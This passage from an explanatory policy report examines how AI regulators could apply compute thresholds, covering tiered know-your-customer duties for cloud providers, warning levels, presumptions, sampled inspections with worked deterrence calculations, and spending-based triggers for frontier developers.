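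California's governor, Gavin Newsom, questioned whether regulators should use compute and cost at all instead of assessing a model's actual risks. The state still put a compute threshold into SB 53 the following year. It apparently hadn't found a better measure to apply before a model's release.

The filter argument is convincing for large models that turn out to be harmless, because the second stage can release them from further duties, but much less so for dangerous models below the threshold, which never reach that stage. Transformer suggests adding reinforcement learning or inference compute to the total, or including any model with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold, though it admits that this last idea is "a bit of a fudge". A regulator can't know that a small model has similar abilities until someone tests it or notices what it can do.

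Hyperdimensional also raises the problem of where to keep the threshold as the industry changes. If governments raise it with the frontier, it will cover only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If they leave it fixed, it will eventually cover much of the industry. Kumar and Manning forecast in 2025 that a threshold within a factor of ten of the frontier would cover about 15 new models a year, while one fixed at 10^25 FLOP would cover a growing number, reaching 48 in 2028.

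#### What is exact measurement worth?

Suppose that, of the 10,000 workloads in the earlier example, 4 of the 10 above the threshold produce a dangerous model, as do 2 of the 9,990 below it. The 90% test would find 3.6 of the six dangerous models on average, not counting any below the threshold that it flagged by mistake. A perfect measurement of compute would find 4. The other two used too little compute to be in scope, so a regulator might gain more from looking for capable small models than from measuring compute more accurately.

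Small errors near the threshold also matter less for safety than for a model's legal status. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP is hardly safer than one trained with 1.1 × 10^25, and the difference between them is far smaller than the 5- to 20-fold effect of later improvements. A missed run at ten times the threshold is more worrying, but much easier to detect from bills and chip records. The $89 million in the worked example is therefore probably too high a price to put on a near miss and could be too low for a very large run.

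A rough estimate is enough to decide which developers should send a notification or answer a few questions. A fine needs more exact evidence, because a company has to know in advance whether the law applies to it, and a court has to be able to check. A treaty ban may also need such evidence, even if a run slightly over the limit is no more dangerous than one slightly under, because each government would want to know that its rival was keeping to the agreed limit.

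## What lies between covering everything and proving each case?

Since light duties need only rough evidence, a regulator could identify every customer, ask the larger ones for an estimate of their compute, and investigate only a few. Other mixed designs change who has to prove that a job was small, or remove the need to assess individual jobs.

### Heavier duties for larger users

Under tiered duties, a customer has to do more as it uses more compute. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggests light identity checks for all customers of American cloud companies and full due diligence for those at the frontier. For full due diligence, the provider would collect the names of directors and board members, find out who owns at least 25% of the customer or otherwise controls it, and ask what the computing was for. A customer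 that couldn't explain where its money came from might lose access.

The table applies three tiers to 10,000 customers. Of these, 300 rent enough chips to cross a threshold, and 10 actually cross it. The $39 figure is the Commerce Department's estimate of the cost of one identity check, and the other costs are invented.

| Duty | Customers | Cost per customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | 10,000 | $39 | $390,000 |
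| Written estimate of training compute | 300 | $1,000 | $300,000 |
| Safety evaluation and outside audit | 10 | $1 million | $10 million |

The tiered system costs about $10.7 million in total, compared with $10 billion if all 10,000 customers had the heaviest duty. Tiers mainly prevent expensive false positives, and the regulator still has a record of everyone else.

A regulator sorting customers into tiers can use only measurements that are available by the time each tier's duties apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Newsom's request, points out that test results are available only after development and the number of users only after release. A duty to protect a model from theft during training therefore can't depend on either, but a duty to commission an audit before release could depend on test results.

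Tiers fail when a customer who warrants close review never reaches the tier that requires it. A developer may stay in the lowest tier if it splits a run among several accounts or if its model is small but dangerous. The regulator would need the power to move a customer up based on other evidence, such as a tip from an employee.

The upper tier can also become too large. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. Due diligence on a few dozen AI developers would cost far less, but the threshold has to stay high enough to cover so few.

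### Warnings before the threshold

Egan and Heim also propose that providers keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and convert it into operations. The provider would start the identity checks early, when a customer reached warning levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the customer reached the threshold without completing the checks, the provider would cut off its access.

Whether the customer who rents 2,000 H100s for 90 days appears to cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP depends on how the provider converts chip time into compute. At 40% utilisation, the customer passes half the threshold on day 73 and finishes before the 80% warning, which would come on day 117. If the provider assumes peak speed, the warnings come on days 29 and 47, and the customer appears to cross the threshold on day 59. A provider could reasonably use peak speed to decide whom to question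 and measured utilisation to decide who had crossed.

A provider has little time to question a much larger customer. With 16,384 H100s at 40% utilisation, a developer reaches 80% of the threshold after about 14 days and the threshold itself less than four days later. Egan and Heim answer that customers usually negotiate orders of this size with a sales team, so the provider knows about them in advance.

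Warnings take little extra work because providers already count chip-hours for billing. They reduce the risk that a regulator learns about a large run only after it has finished, but they also flag many customers who won't cross the threshold. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run. A customer whose account shows 10^25 operations may therefore have used only 2.5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^24 on that run, or less if the total also includes inference.

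Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers would use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. This was plausible in 2023, when they proposed a threshold around the level of GPT-4, which only a handful of models would have reached. It is less plausible for a fixed threshold of 10^25, which more companies can afford to reach each year. A legal threshold also gives developers a reason to stop just below it.

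The running total needs a start date. If it never resets, every long-term customer will eventually set off a warning, while a total that resets each January could miss a run that continues into the new year. Splitting work among providers is a larger problem, because a developer that performs 45% of the threshold amount with each of three providers reaches 135% without setting off a warning.

To catch this, Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would let two providers find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. They also want the government to publish antitrust guidance, since the providers are competitors. American antitrust authorities have already said that companies may share information about cybersecurity threats, which is a partial precedent.

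### Presuming that large users crossed the threshold

A regulator could presume that anyone with enough chips to cross the threshold has done so, and let them show otherwise. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the US chip rule presumes that a seller knows of a prohibited use if a data centre won't answer questions. Presuming that the threshold has been crossed would go further than the EU rule, because the regulator would not have to establish the crossing first.

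The main benefit of a presumption is fewer false negatives, because a large user can't avoid coverage by keeping quiet. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that a law may have little effect if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them, and cites earlier AI rules in New York that produced widespread non-compliance. The drawback is that a presumption burdens large users who never trained anything near the threshold.

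#### A university with 1,000 H100s

A law could presume that anyone with more than 800 H100s has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, because 800 could perform about that many operations in a year at 40% utilisation. It would presume this of a university that owns 1,000 H100s, even if the university uses them mostly for climate models.

The university can leave some hours unexplained if it shows that its largest training run and all its unexplained computing add up to less than 10^25 operations. Its chips provide 8.76 million chip-hours a year, and the share it must explain depends on how fast the regulator assumes the chips ran during the unexplained hours. The table leaves out any AI training that the university declares.

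| Assumed speed during unexplained hours | Chip-hours it can leave unexplained | Share it must explain |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation | 7.0 million | 20% |
| 16-bit arithmetic, peak speed | 2.8 million | 68% |
| 8-bit arithmetic, peak speed | 1.4 million | 84% |

The best starting point is the log from the software that assigns jobs to chips, which normally records who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. The university would add up the climate jobs and report an estimate of the compute used for any AI training. It would probably have some training to report, because climate researchers increasingly train neural networks to forecast the weather.

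The regulator would then want evidence that the jobs described as climate simulation really were. Electricity bills can't distinguish climate simulation from AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power-based detection mistakes other work for AI training. Heim and colleagues think other technical measurements can probably distinguish scientific computing from AI.

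Knowing the type of arithmetic could be especially useful here. Traditional climate models mostly use 64-bit numbers, and an H100 can perform at most about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, a fifteenth of its 16-bit peak. At that speed, all 1,000 chips would perform only about 2.1 × 10^24 operations in a year. Trustworthy readings showing 64-bit work for most of the year could therefore settle the question.

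But the university owns the machines and could alter the readings. An inspector could compare the log with grant reports and published papers, then pick a few jobs and ask the university to rerun parts of them. The university would have to show the inspector the code for those jobs, but it could keep the rest private.

The log may be sensitive because other departments probably use the same chips, perhaps for medical research or for a company that pays for secrecy. The university could replace the departments' names with codes, as long as the inspector could find out what a selected job was.

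A presumption works badly when an innocent user has poor records. If the university had deleted most of its logs, it might have to follow rules for frontier developers, including publishing a safety framework for a model it never trained. A better penalty for missing records would be an inspection and an order to keep better records. A dishonest user with convincing false logs could still avoid the rules, so a presumption also needs some inspections.

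### Declarations with sampled inspections

Tax authorities accept most returns without an audit, and a compute regulator could do the same. Every large user would declare its biggest training run, and inspectors would check a random sample, along with any declaration that looked suspicious. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that neither the EU act nor President Biden's order had developed robust spot checks.

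Sampling spares most honest users an inspection. It works mainly by making lies too risky, not by finding every one. If a false declaration saves a developer an amount G, the expected fine outweighs the saving when:

p × q × F > G

Here p is the chance of an inspection, q is the chance that the inspection exposes the lie, and F is the fine. The table assumes that lying saves €1 million and that q is 80%.

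| Chance of inspection | Chance of getting caught | Fine needed to deter the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | More than €125 million |
| 5% | 4% | More than €25 million |
| 20% | 16% | More than €6.25 million |
| 100% | 80% | More than €1.25 million |

With a 5% chance of inspection, the EU's maximum fine of €15 million for a small provider gives an expected loss of €600,000, so lying would still pay. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is €300 million and the expected loss is €12 million. That would deter it from lying to save €1 million, but not from lying to release a model early and earn an extra €100 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would give an expected loss of $40,000.

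A regulator can raise the chance of getting caught without making many more inspections. If developers had to keep their records for five years and each inspection covered all five, a lie would face five chances of discovery. With a 4% chance each year, the total would be:

1 − 0.96^5 ≈ 18%

The necessary fine would fall from €25 million to about €5.4 million.

Inspectors can also ignore users who couldn't have crossed the threshold. Inspecting 5% of 10,000 users takes 500 visits. If bills show that only 300 had enough chips, 60 visits give each of those a 20% chance of inspection. Suppose ten of the 300 lied. The chance that inspectors visit none of them is about 60% under the first plan and about 11% under the second. Egan and Heim also suggest rewards for whistleblowers, which would increase liars' risk of being caught even in years without a visit.

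Banking provides some evidence that visible penalties increase reporting. Egan and Heim recount that regulators didn't enforce the cash-reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply, but customers also became more evasive. Fining a cloud company could similarly improve its reports while giving developers more reason to hide runs from it.

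Deterrence is weakest near the threshold. An inspector can rarely prove that a developer lied about a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations when honest estimates can be wrong by 30%, so q would be much lower than 80%. Large fines also do little to deter a start-up that has already spent its money, or a government that would be fining itself.

### Lighter duties for facilities that can't easily train large models

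A data centre that only answers users' questions could qualify for lighter duties by adopting the network limits described earlier. Slow connections between small groups of chips would make large training runs impractical. This arrangement prevents false positives among large inference services without anyone reading users' conversations.

Biden's order contained a weak version of this idea. According to Heim and colleagues, a cluster had to be reported only if it exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. But a network at half that speed could send a copy of a 405-billion-parameter model in about two minutes. The criterion helped identify clusters built for large training runs, but staying below it didn't make such a run impractical. The limit of one megabyte per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested is 12,500 times slower than the order's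 networking threshold.

The size of the groups should depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 instead of 10^25, a group could have 1,280 H100s instead of 128 and still need about six years to reach it, which would give operators much more freedom.

Operators would have to give up flexibility to get the exemption. A company that uses its chips for a chatbot by day and for training at night couldn't qualify. The university probably couldn't either, because climate models divide the atmosphere among many chips that constantly exchange data.

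The exemption would also need frequent checks. If the operator of the inference service with 16,384 H100s secretly reconnected its groups, they could reach 10^25 operations in about 18 days at 40% utilisation. An annual inspection would easily miss that, so inspectors would need to seal the cables or measure the traffic continuously. The operator should still have to register the site and report any change to its network.

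Even a perfect network limit leaves one gap under the EU's method of counting compute. An exempt facility could generate private training text for a model that its operator trains elsewhere, so the operator would have to declare any output it used for training.

### Duties based on the company

A regulator can avoid measuring workloads by placing duties on companies that spend a lot on AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on researching and developing general AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

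#### The argument for it

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often have to use rough proxies, but think training compute is becoming a worse one. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. Its training compute was almost certainly below the 10^26 threshold in the California bill that Newsom vetoed that year.

They also expect training compute to become harder to define. For example, a model might keep learning while people use it, which would make inference and training the same activity. A developer might also use a very large model to discover a better design for a small one, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the large model's compute counted. If states answered such questions differently, the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another. Developers would have a reason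 to exploit the definitions, and regulators would have to spend time auditing their calculations.

Their other main argument is that many dangers don't come from a single model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also combine two models that are fairly safe on their own. A duty on the company can cover all of this. The company could report regularly on new dangerous abilities in any of its systems, and the law wouldn't have to define when an updated model becomes a new one.

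When duties like these depend on a company's spending, the regulator can check the company's accounts instead of its chip records, and doesn't need to establish whether a particular run used 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25 operations. Spending also changes more slowly than training methods, so legislators would probably have to update the rule less often.

The revenue criteria in California and New York lack this advantage, because a company must also have crossed the compute threshold. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, reports that Illinois and a draft federal bill use matching definitions. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a compromise in which training one model above 10^26 would bring all of a company's risky activities under the law. A regulator would then need to prove one crossing per company instead of one per model.

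#### New entrants

The strongest objection to using company size is that a small company can build an important model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as an example, and notes that even OpenAI and Anthropic were fairly small by measures such as headcount. It also warns that general measures of company size could cover a huge firm in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

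Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger avoids the second problem because it counts only spending on general AI research. It also covers a new company as soon as the company plans to spend $1 billion in a year. But Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million, so a start-up with a research budget of $400 million could pay for several such runs and have no duties under the trigger.

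Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They say they "do not have any very good answer" to how governments should regulate those models. They suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient and perhaps writing separate rules for a particular group of smaller firms. Maldonado would instead define frontier models by their abilities and have a federal body update the definition. This definition could cover a small developer's model, but someone would have to test the model first.

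#### Subsidiaries and accounting

A company could divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none spent $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example through the common-control tests in banking law. They also think such attempts would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. Their reply is fairly convincing for corporate groups, but less so for a start-up that depends on a large investor's chips but does not belong to that investor.

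Deciding what counts as research spending may be harder. A company that pays $1.5 billion for chips could claim that it used 60% of them for research and the rest for its chatbot, which would put its research spending at $900 million. To check that claim, an auditor would have to find out what the chips were used for, which is the problem the rule was supposed to avoid. A trigger based on all spending on AI chips would be easier to verify, but it would also cover companies that only run existing models.

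*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that poor accounting rules could let developers leave large parts of their work out of the total. One example is a rule that ignores abandoned branches of development. The same could happen with a spending limit, although auditors can compare the developer's claim with the overall figure in company accounts.

#### State projects

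Spending rules work poorly for governments. A military laboratory may have no revenue, keep its budget secret, and get its chips from another part of the government at no recorded cost. A domestic law could cover public bodies, but the government would be enforcing it against itself.

A more basic problem for an international agreement is that financial disclosures would not show whether each country was complying. Even if the United States required every large American AI company to publish audited accounts, China would still not know whether an American intelligence agency had trained a larger model. Neither government could enforce a ban on large training runs by looking at research budgets, because a company can spend $1 billion without breaking the ban, or break it while spending much less.
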